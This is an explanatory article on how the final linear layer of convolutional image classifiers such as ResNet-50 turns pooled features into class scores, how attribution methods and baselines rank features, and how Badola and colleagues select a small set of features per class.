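# Identifying class-specific features in the final layers of deep convolutional networks

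## How a convolutional network's last layers produce a class decision

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a stack of layers, most of which slide small grids of learned weights (filters) across the output of the previous layer. In a classifier, the last layer gives each possible class, such as "hen" or "garden spider", a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The last layer computes these scores from a list of numbers called features, each of which roughly measures how strongly some visual pattern appears in the image. Researchers studying class-specific features try to find, for each class, the small group of features that accounts for its score. In *Decomposing the Deep*, for example, Badola, Roy and colleagues (2021) set out to show that a deep network needs only a few filters per class to reach its decision.

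The last layers are a natural place to look for class-specific features, partly because their arithmetic can be written in one line. Earlier studies that Badola and colleagues review also found that filters near the output match recognisable concepts better, while those near the input respond to colour and texture.

Three image datasets recur in this work. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. CUB-200-2011 has photographs of 200 bird species, some of which differ only in a detail of the head or wing.

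### From feature maps to probabilities

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is still a common test case. Given a photograph of a hen cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, the network's successive stages shrink the grid of positions and add filters until the last block outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Each map records how strongly one channel responds at each of 49 positions. Every block adds its own input to its result, channel by channel, so map number *j* combines the outputs of several filters that share that channel number. After each addition, a rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, so no cell in the final maps is negative.

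Global average pooling then reduces each map to its mean:

$$f_j = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} f_j(x,y)$$

The result is a vector of 2,048 non-negative features. The vector has no spatial dimensions, so its features are less sensitive to where the hen stands in the frame.

In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed this kind of pooling, partly for interpretability, to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of most networks of the time, in which every output depends on every input. Their network had exactly one final feature map per class, and the average of each map went into the last step as that class's score, with no weights in between. On CIFAR-10 this gave a test error of 10.41%, against 10.88% for the better of two fully connected versions. ResNet-50 keeps the pooling but adds a learned layer after it that mixes 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so maps and classes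 no longer match one to one. The search for class-specific features is largely an attempt to recover something like that match.

The learned layer consists of a matrix with 1,000 rows, one per class, and 2,048 columns, one per feature, plus one constant (a bias) per class. The score of class *c*, its logit, is

$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{cj}\, f_j + b_c$$

Each product $w_{cj} f_j$ is the contribution of feature *j* to class *c*. Since features are never negative, a contribution has the sign of its weight. Badola and colleagues report that about half the weights are positive and half negative, so the layer sums much evidence both for and against each class. They also point out that the layer computes a separate dot product for every class, so one can drop features from the sum for "hen" without changing the logit of any other class.

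The probabilities are another matter, because the final step ties the classes together. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An invented case with three features, two classes and no biases shows how the pieces interact.

| Feature | Activation | Weight, class A | Contribution to A | Weight, class B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
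| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 1.4 | | 0.6 |

Softmax turns the 0.8 gap between the scores for A and B into a probability of about 69% for class A. Feature 1 makes the largest contribution to A, but it adds nearly as much to B, so it accounts for only 0.1 of the gap, and Feature 2 accounts for the other 0.7. Feature 3 has the largest weight for A but contributes nothing because it is inactive in this image.

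As the example illustrates, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that a single logit is meaningless on its own. The same applies to contributions, since adding 0.2 to feature *j*'s weight for every class changes all its contributions but none of the predictions. In practice, training removes most of this freedom to shift the weights. He and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the solution in which each feature's weights average zero across the classes. A contribution in a normally trained layer is therefore best read as evidence for a class relative to the average class, and the safest quantity to use is the difference between two classes' contributions.

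### Why earlier layers have no such sum

The identity for the logit is exact because the final layer computes the score linearly from the features. *NObSP* (2026), which presents a method for dividing a network's prediction among its inputs, starts from the same structure, in which the final layer is linear and all the non-linearity lies in the mapping from the input to the penultimate layer.

One step further back, a ReLU means that the filters' separate contributions need not add up to the output. Suppose two filters send 3 and −2 to a unit that adds them and applies a ReLU, giving an output of 1. Without the first filter the output would be 0, so its contribution seems to be 1. Without the second it would be 3, so that filter's contribution seems to be −2. These contributions add up to −1, not 1. Each filter's contribution depends on the other's value, and this problem recurs at every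 layer of a deep network.

Interpretability methods for the transformer versions of CLIP, a family of image encoders trained together with text, write the output as a sum of contributions from the layers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains that this is impossible for the ResNet versions because a non-linearity follows each layer, even though the network has shortcuts that add each block's input to its result.

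The contributions of earlier filters must therefore be estimated. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this for selected blocks throughout ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its standard method is integrated gradients, which tracks the score's sensitivity to a unit along a path from a baseline to the unit's actual value, here in 10 steps. The resulting contributions also add up to the score, but they depend on the choice of method and path, whereas the products at the output layer are the actual numbers the network adds.

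Each feature in a logit's weighted sum corresponds to a single filter only if pooling leads directly into the output layer. VGG-19, an older network, has two fully connected layers of 4,096 units before its output layer. Its logits are also weighted sums, but each of the 4,096 inputs is a mixture of all the last feature maps.

### Class activation mapping

Averaging and weighting are both linear operations, so their order does not matter. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. They took the weighted sum before pooling, separately at each position:

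$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, f_j(x,y), \qquad z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives a heat map. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their network, trained without boxes, reached a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on the 2014 ImageNet challenge, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes.

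For each class in ResNet-50, the products of feature activations and class weights form a table of 2,048 features by 49 cells, or about 100,000 entries. Summing the table over the features gives the class activation map, which shows which locations support the class. Summing it over the cells and dividing by 49 gives each feature's contribution to the class score, which can't be recovered from the map, nor the map from the contributions.

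*Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to other architectures by using gradients in place of the output weights. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proved that for networks such as ResNets, Grad-CAM and their own HiResCAM give the same map as CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer. In other architectures, the methods give different maps, and Grad-CAM can highlight places that the network did not use.

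Averaging over cells can also hide evidence for the correct class. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the output layer to each cell separately and recorded which class ranked first. A pretrained ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one cell overlapping the object in 94.3% of all the validation images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, the model classified 7.2% of images correctly, while the correct class ranked first in at least one cell in 38.9%. This comparison favors the per-cell measure, which needs only one correct cell among dozens. Even so, the results are consistent with the algebra, in which strong evidence from a small object contributes little to the average.

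The map is exact for the cells of the final grid, but enlarging it to cover the photograph can put the evidence in the wrong place, because a cell can depend on pixels outside the patch beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) altered an image step by step to drive a single cell of the final feature map towards zero and recorded which pixels changed. In ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, some cells depended on a bear's head or ear, and others on large parts of its body and the background, well outside the pixels beneath the cell. Their ImageNet example is a single image, but they found the same effect in face-recognition networks, and more of it in the deeper ones.

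The usual way of drawing the map also loses information. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) object in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that the standard procedure discards negative values and rescales the rest by the maximum, so the map no longer adds up to the network's output. Adding a constant to all logits also changes the map, even though the classifier's behavior stays the same.

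### Why an exact sum is not yet an explanation

ResNet-50's output layer has 2,048,000 weights. Every class draws on all 2,048 features, many with small weights, and the features are unlabeled. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. A complete list of contributions to "hen" would correctly account for the logit but wouldn't explain how the network recognizes hens.

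Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured the difficulty with human annotators. Without naming the class, they showed the annotators pictures of five features drawn at random from those with the highest weights for that class, along with the weights. The annotators then tried to pick which of three images the model gave the highest probability for the class. With an ordinary dense output layer, in which each class uses all features, they were right 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Five features are a tiny fraction of those a dense layer uses to score a class, so the result probably owes as much to how thinly the score is spread across features as to how hard each feature is to interpret.

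A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the model classified a particular photograph as "hen", while a global explanation covers how the model treats hens in general. Draelos and Carin illustrate the difference with a simple regression, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain a single prediction and the coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe the model. For the output layer, the local explanation is the list of contributions for one image, and the global explanation is the class's row of weights.

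Neither the contributions from a single image nor the weights alone are quite enough to find class-specific features. The contributions may reflect an odd background, and Wong and colleagues cite work showing that explanations of single cases can mislead people about a model's overall behaviour. The weights don't reflect how often a feature is active. Feature 3 in the table above has the largest weight for class A, but it would hardly matter to that class if it were inactive in nearly all of the class's images. A claim that about ten features drive "hen" is about the whole class, so it has to combine the weights with the activations that images of hens produce. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, did this by averaging, and then had people inspect only the top five features per class because 2,048 were too many.

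For any such shortlist, we still have to ask which features matter to the class and what we learn from knowing them. Arithmetic and experiments can answer much of the first question. The second is harder because a few features might reproduce a class's score almost perfectly and still respond to patterns that nobody can name, or to the background of the images, such as the farmyard around a hen.

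## Measuring how much each feature contributes to a class

To shortlist features for a class, a researcher needs a score for each feature-class pair. Several scoring methods are available, and they can rank the same features in quite different orders. The following example uses an invented image with four features, two classes and no biases.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Logit |
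|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Weight, class A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Weight, class B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Contribution to A | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Contribution to B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| A minus B | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.1 |

Softmax gives class A a probability of 89%. Feature 1 is the most active, Feature 4 has the largest weight for A, and Feature 2 contributes most to A. Feature 1 adds 1.0 to A's logit but 1.5 to B's, so it favours B over A.

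### The candidate scores

Activation, $f_j$, measures how strongly a pattern appears in the image, whether or not the class depends on it. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a St Bernard on grass, where the grass may account for much of the network's activity without affecting the decision. A feature's activation in a given image is also the same for every class, so activation can't distinguish the features that contribute to class A from those that contribute to class B.

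The weight, $w_{cj}$, is how much class *c*'s logit rises when feature *j* rises by one unit. It does not depend on the image, which is why Feature 4 is first on A's list even though it contributes nothing. Weights also depend on each feature's scale. Halving a feature's activations and doubling its weights would leave every logit unchanged but move the feature up any ranking by weight.

The contribution, $w_{cj}f_j$, is free of the scale problem but describes only one image. For a whole class, the natural extension is the mean contribution over a set of images $J_c$:

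$$s_{cj} = \frac{1}{|J_c|}\sum_{x \in J_c} w_{cj}\, f_j(x)$$

Singla and Feizi used this score to pick five features per class. According to *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), they averaged over the training images that the network classified as *c*, which may differ from the images labelled *c*. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the procedure from 232 classes to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gave people 5,000 class-feature pairs to inspect.

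A feature can matter a great deal to a few images and still have a low mean contribution. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird". If a feeder feature contributed 4 to those images and nothing to the rest, its mean contribution would be 0.6, below that of a feature contributing 1 to every image. Fel and colleagues therefore also report the prevalence and reliability of combinations of features. Prevalence is based on how often a combination is the most important one in an image of the class, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important in 90% of images. A combination that responded to piles of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%.

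Researchers can also measure how closely a feature tracks the label without using the weights. Correlation compares the feature's activation with a variable that is 1 for images of the class and 0 for all others. Mutual information measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It captures nonlinear relationships but doesn't show their direction, so a feature that is reliably inactive for hens can score as high as one that is reliably active.

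Both measure what the output layer could have learned from a feature, which may differ from what it did learn. A feature can correlate strongly with "hen" and have a weight of zero, or have a large weight without correlating with "hen". For example, suppose one feature measures red combs plus the brightness of the image, and another measures brightness alone. Weights of 1 and −1 cancel brightness out of the score, so the score depends on the brightness feature even though that feature may have no correlation with "hen". Anyone who took its large weight to mean that brightness is evidence about hens would be wrong. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) cites similar warnings about medical imaging, where researchers often plot a linear classifier's weights as a map of importance.

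### Why the attribution methods agree at this layer

Researchers have also developed many attribution methods, which divide a network's output among its inputs. Most of them compare each input with a baseline, a value $b_j$ that stands for the feature's absence. In a linear output layer, four of the best known give the same answer:

- Gradient times input multiplies the logit's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's distance from its baseline. The sensitivity $\partial z_c / \partial f_j$ is just $w_{cj}$. The usual version multiplies by the feature itself, which amounts to a baseline of zero.
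- Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity along its path from the baseline, and that average is also $w_{cj}$ because the sensitivity never changes.
- Removal of one feature replaces $f_j$ with $b_j$ and records the fall in the logit. Every other term in the sum stays the same.
- Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. In a plain sum, the order makes no difference.

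The common result is

$$\phi_{cj} = w_{cj}\,(f_j - b_j)$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind for gradient times input, integrated gradients, removal, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. In a linear model, removing any group of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their attributions. They also proved a converse, that none of these methods can guarantee this for groups of every size in a nonlinear model, because one number per feature can't describe how features interact.

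A feature's Shapley value depends on how absent features are filled in, and there is more than one way to do this. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, gives the formula $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ for a linear model with independent inputs, so the baseline is each input's average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula and derives what replaces it when the inputs depend on each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions. The interventional version fills in absent features without regard to the present ones and keeps the simple formula. The observational version uses values predicted from the present features and is much harder to compute.

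The observational and interventional versions can disagree sharply. If two features always have the same value and only one has a nonzero weight, the observational version splits the credit equally between them. The interventional version is better for finding the features that an output layer uses, because it gives no credit to a feature with zero weight.

### What Fel and colleagues prove

Fel and colleagues asked which attribution methods are best at this layer according to three standard tests. In the deletion test, features are set to zero, starting with the most important, and a method scores better if the class's logit falls quickly. The insertion test starts from a vector of zeros and restores features, so a faster rise in the logit is better. The third test, μFidelity, removes random groups of features and measures how closely the fall in the logit correlates with each group's total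 importance. Fel and colleagues' theorems cover combinations of features, of which a single feature is the simplest case.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, removal and RISE achieve the best possible result on all three tests. RISE scales the features by random amounts and averages the logit over the trials that leave a given feature intact. At the output layer, its score is half the feature's contribution plus a constant shared by all features, so it ranks the features in the same order as their contributions.

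The proof for deletion and insertion uses the theory of matroids, structures on which a greedy choice at each step is also the best overall. In the example, removing a feature lowers the logit by that feature's contribution, whatever else is already missing, so the logit falls fastest when the largest contributions are removed first. In that order, A's logit goes from 4.7 to 2.0, 1.0 and 0. In order of activation, it goes from 4.7 to 3.7, 1.0 and 0. In order of weight, the first removal leaves the logit unchanged.

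Other methods do worse here. Saliency uses the gradient alone, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a linear layer, both reduce to the weights. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies under noise, but the gradient of a linear layer is constant, so every feature gets a score of zero.

The theorems have two limitations. All three tests remove a feature by setting it to zero, which by construction favours methods with a zero baseline. The tests also track the logit of only one class. Disabling Feature 1 for both classes lowers A's logit from 4.7 to 3.7, which counts as a success for a method that ranks Feature 1 highly. But it lowers B's logit by more, from 2.6 to 1.1, so the probability of A rises from 89% to 93%.

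### Choosing a baseline

Once the method is chosen, the ranking of features still depends on the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing it by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used an image of zeros, which matches the background of the pictures. For DNA sequences, one of their baselines was the expected frequency of each of the four letters.

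For class A in the example, three reasonable baselines put three different features first. The two sets of average activations are again invented.

| Baseline | Baseline activations | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Average image | 4, 2.5, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.95 |
| Average image of A | 5, 3.5, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.95 |

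Feature 2 contributes most when the baseline is zero. But it is nearly as active in an average image, so Feature 3 contributes most when the average image is the baseline. Compared with a typical image of A, the absence of Feature 4 stands out most. An inactive feature can therefore count as evidence when the baseline is not zero, which is impossible with a zero baseline.

In each row, the scores add up to the difference between the logit for this image and the logit at the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, calls this property completeness and treats it as a requirement. It also notes that most networks have a baseline input, such as a black image, for which the prediction is close to zero. For the output layer, a vector of zeros is an easy baseline to interpret because it leaves only the biases, though probably no photograph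 produces one.

Neuhaus and colleagues measure from the average image of the class because they want to find what varies within it. That baseline cannot rank features for the class as a whole, since each feature's score averages to zero over the class's images. The average over all images works better. If $\mu_{cj}$ is feature *j*'s mean activation in class *c* and $\mu_j$ its mean over the whole dataset, the class score becomes

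$$w_{cj}\,(\mu_{cj} - \mu_j) = w_{cj}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, y_c)}{\pi_c}$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for images of the class and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_c$ is the share of images that belong to it. The covariance is the quantity behind correlation with the label. This score is therefore high only if the feature tracks the class and the output layer uses it, which makes it a good default for finding class-specific features. A feature that is equally active in every class gets a score of zero, however large its weight.

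Changing the baseline moves a constant from one part of the sum to another. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes the general problem that the data constrain only the sum of the terms, so several ways of dividing it fit equally well. A convention, such as making every term average zero, removes the ambiguity, but the paper questions whether a unique division is necessarily interpretable.

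### Same predictions, different contributions

No choice of baseline removes the other ambiguity, the freedom to shift every class's weights together. Take any vector $v$ with one number per feature and add it to the weights of every class. Each logit becomes $z_c + v \cdot f$, and softmax gives

$$p'_c = \frac{e^{z_c + v\cdot f}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + v \cdot f}} = \frac{e^{v\cdot f}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{v\cdot f}\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

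The probabilities are identical for every image, but feature *j*'s contribution to every class has changed by $v_j f_j$, or by $v_j(f_j - b_j)$ with a baseline.

Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to both rows of the example raises Feature 1's weight to 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B. Its contribution to A increases from 1.0 to 6.0, well above Feature 2's 2.7. The logits are now 9.7 and 7.6, still 2.1 apart, so A's probability is still 89%. Feature 1 is now the largest contributor to A, even though Feature 1 still favours B and the classifier behaves exactly as before.

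Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe an extreme case in which a feature has the same weight for every class. Such a feature cannot affect any probability, but its contribution to a logit can be arbitrarily large. Two training runs could produce equivalent networks that rank two such features in opposite orders. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) extends the argument from gradients to methods based on finite differences, including DeepLIFT.

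Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, found the same problem in a broader family of models, in which each feature affects a class's score through a curve. A linear output layer is the case where all the curves are straight lines. Their example shows six models with one feature and three classes that make identical predictions, even though all the curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third.

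Weight decay removes most of this freedom in an ordinary trained network by favouring weights whose mean across the classes is zero for each feature. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which is often used to make an output layer sparse, favours a median of zero instead. Contributions from two layers trained with different penalties may therefore not be comparable, even if the layers make the same predictions.

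The ambiguity also affects experiments that edit a single row of weights. Suppose a researcher deletes Feature 1 from A's sum but not from B's. A still wins by 3.7 to 2.6 with the original weights, but loses by 3.7 to 7.6 with the shifted weights. Deleting the feature from both sums gives 3.7 against 1.1 with either set of weights. Even when the removal is sound, a single logit is a poor measure of its effect. For tests that delete pixels, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* recommends measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy rather than in logits.

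### Comparing a class with its rivals

The simplest remedy is to compare two classes directly:

$$(w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})(f_j - b_j)$$

The $v$ added to both rows cancels. In the example, with a zero baseline, Feature 2 adds 2.4 to the gap, Feature 3 adds 0.2, and Feature 1 subtracts 0.5, for a total of 2.1. The drawback is that each pair of classes needs its own list. Each ImageNet class has 999 rivals, which makes 499,500 pairs in all.

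Comparing every class with one reference class takes less work but can mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on all births in the United States in 2011, with one class for infants who survived and 11 for causes of death. In the usual plots, which compare each cause with survival, the risk of all 11 fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert asked why the causes didn't differ more. Zhang and colleagues then added the same function to all 12 curves for each feature, choosing it so that each curve rose and fell with the average predicted probability of its class. The new plots showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents.

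A second remedy gives one list per class. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, subtract each feature's mean weight over the *n* classes:

$$\bar{w}_{cj} = w_{cj} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_{kj}$$

Centring leaves the predictions unchanged, and a feature with equal weights for all classes then contributes nothing. For A, the four contributions become −0.25, 1.2, 0.1 and 0. These are half the differences between A and B because there are only two classes. In general, a feature's centred contribution to a class is the average difference between its contribution to that class and its contribution to each class on the list, including the class itself.

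Because this method subtracts an average over all classes, a feature can have a high centred weight for a class even when similar classes share that feature. For example, if a trunk feature has a weight of 1 for three elephant classes and 0 for the other 997, its centred weight for each elephant class is 0.997, although it can't help to tell those classes apart. The result also depends on which classes are in the dataset, so adding a hundred dog breeds would change the centred weights for "hen". In a sparse output layer, centring undoes the sparsity by replacing many of the zeros with small nonzero weights.

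Probabilities offer a comparison that concentrates on the serious rivals. From the derivative of softmax that Lerma and Lucas work out, the sensitivity of a class's probability to a feature is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial f_j} = p_c\Big(w_{cj} - \sum_k p_k\, w_{kj}\Big)$$

This subtracts an average in which each class counts in proportion to its probability, so an elephant class is compared mainly with other elephant classes. But the sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods that suffer from this problem. Results on pixels are also mixed. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods related to class activation maps did better when they explained probabilities, while methods related to integrated gradients did better with logits.

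Zintgraf and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, $p_c/(1-p_c)$, in their prediction difference analysis. Log-odds keep changing even when the probability is close to 1. With two classes, they equal the difference between the logits, which is 2.1 in the example. With more classes, they depend on the other classes' logits through the logarithm of a sum, so the effects of single features no longer add up exactly.

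The method slides a small window across the image, replaces the pixels inside it with values sampled to fit the surroundings, and records how the output changes. Zintgraf and colleagues applied it to AlexNet with a photograph of an elephant, for which the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. Before softmax, the maps of evidence for the three classes looked similar, since the same characteristics identify all of them. After softmax, the maps differed, showing that the network used the ears to tell the classes apart. When another network classified a picture of a cockatoo, the face supported "cockatoo" while parts of the body counted against it, probably because they resembled the runner-up, "white wolf".

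These results come from single photographs judged by eye, but the elephant result is what the algebra implies, because evidence that raises all three logits equally cancels in softmax. Ranking features by mean contribution would likewise tend to give the three elephant classes similar sets, full of features that separate elephants from everything else. Ranking them by differences between the elephant classes would favour features that detect the ears.

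## Selecting a small set of features for each class in a trained network

A score such as the mean contribution ranks all of a network's features for a class but doesn't determine how many of them the class needs. Badola and colleagues tried to answer that question with a simple method for any trained network whose features feed into a single output layer. The method needs no extra training, unlike the class-specific gates that partly inspired it, which a network has to learn along with its filters. It chooses features by activation alone and ignores the output weights, which explains several of its weaknesses.

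### The histogram method

The method has two settings, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and repeats the same steps for every class:

1. Run each training image of the class through the network and note its $k_1$ most active features.
2. Count how often each feature appears in these lists, which gives a histogram for the class.
3. Keep the $k_2$ features with the highest counts as the class's set, $S_c$.
4. Compute the class's logit from those features alone, with their original weights. Leaving the bias aside, this is $\sum_{j \in S_c} w_{cj} f_j$.

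A new image's label is unknown, so the layer still computes a logit for every class from that class's own set of features, then predicts the class with the highest logit.

In this invented example, the class "hen" has four training images and five features, and $k_1$ is 2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
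| Image 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Image 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Times in the top two | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight for "hen" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Mean contribution | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

With $k_2 = 2$, the method keeps Features 1 and 2. Feature 5 has a higher mean activation than Feature 2, but it usually ranks third, so it counts only once. The method drops Feature 3, although its large weight makes it contribute most to the logit.

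*Summit* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising what an image classifier has learned, had already described the same count of top channels per class and noted its weakness, which is that it ignores activation values. If a single channel dominates an image, the count still includes $k_1 - 1$ others, and if many channels are about equally active, it includes only $k_1$ of them. For activations, *Summit* therefore goes down each image's list of channels until they account for 3% of the total.

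The count also becomes less informative as $k_1$ grows. If $k_1$ equalled the number of features, every feature would appear in every list, so all the bars of the histogram would be the same height. Badola and colleagues got their best results for a given $k_1$ when $k_2$ equalled $k_1$. They also found that a very large $k_1$ lowered accuracy when $k_2$ was held fixed.

### Accuracy with a few features per class

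Badola and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small network with 64 features. They set $k_1$ to 5 because the five most active features covered 90% of the activation. The network classified 91.17% of validation images correctly with all 64 features, 88.59% with five per class, and 84.16% with three. After one epoch of retraining (one pass through the training images), the five-feature version reached 91.51%. The sparser layer may not explain this small gain over the original, since another epoch might also have improved the full network.

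Selecting a small set was harder on ImageNet. Covering 90% of the activation took a very large number of features, so the selection for each class was limited to 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, or about 2.4%. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.8%, then recovered to 73.9% after about ten epochs of retraining.

Only the 64.8% accuracy describes the original network, where about ten percentage points of accuracy depended on features outside the sets. The 73.9% accuracy shows that a network can learn to classify almost as well with 50 features per class, but retraining can change what the features detect as well as how the output layer weighs them. Refitting only the output layer, as Wong and colleagues did, leaves the features unchanged.

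Part of the initial loss probably comes from ignoring the weights. Suppose one feature responds to any sharply focused photograph and has about the same weight for every class. It would take up a place in nearly every set but have almost no effect on the decision.

The method also tends to drop evidence against a class. A network might have a large negative weight for "hen" on a feature that detects webbed feet. That feature is rarely active in photographs of hens, so the method leaves it out of the hen set, and the hen logit computed from that set is too high for a photograph of a duck. Because roughly half the weights in these layers are negative, such omissions could account for much of the difference between the full sum and the sum over the selected features.

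Badola and colleagues found that selecting by the size of the weights did worse than selecting by activation, as did combining the top features with the top weights. Neither method is the same as ranking by contribution.

The method is also meant to reduce computation. It cuts the output layer's multiplications from 640 to 50 for ResNet-20 and from 2,048,000 to 50,000 for ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 as a whole takes about 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image by He and colleagues' count, so the method saves only about 0.05% of the total. The network's last convolution, which turns 512 channels into 2,048 at each of 49 positions, takes about 51 million multiplications, or 25 times as many as the full output layer. The stronger argument for the method is that it saves storage, since the output layer holds about 8% of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters.

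### Dimension, depth and width

Badola and colleagues conclude from these results that a network's decision surface (the boundaries between classes in feature space) lies on a low-dimensional manifold. They also conclude that deeper networks have lower-dimensional representations in the final layer.

The decision among all classes can remain high-dimensional even when each class uses a small set of features. With 50 features per class, the choice between two classes depends on at most 100 features, but the choice among all 1,000 classes depends on every feature that appears in any set. The sets have 50,000 entries in total, enough to include each of the 2,048 features 24 times.

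Counting directions in feature space leads to the same conclusion. With ten classes, the full output layer of ResNet-20 computes ten weighted sums, and only the differences between them affect the prediction. The decision therefore depends on at most nine directions in the 64-dimensional space, even though every class uses every feature. Cutting each class down to five features leaves that limit at nine. For ResNet-50 the limit is 999 directions, with or without the cut. All the classes would have to share the same 50 features to bring it down to 50, and the sets would then not be class-specific. Badola and colleagues want sets that overlap as little as possible, which works against a low-dimensional decision.

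*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* reports that in ResNet-50, contributions become concentrated in fewer channels towards the output, while the average contributions for the 1,000 classes become more varied, so it takes more principal components to capture 95% of their variance. Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth. This suggests that feature sets chosen by contribution could be smaller than those chosen by activation, especially since some highly active units lower the score.

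The evidence on depth comes from 13 networks tested on ImageNet with 50 features per class and no retraining. The last column gives the accuracy with 50 features per class divided by the accuracy with all features.

| Network | Features | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, 50 per class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 74.5% | 64.8% | 86.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 76.0% | 68.2% | 89.7% |
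| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 90.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 77.3% | 75.0% | 97.1% |
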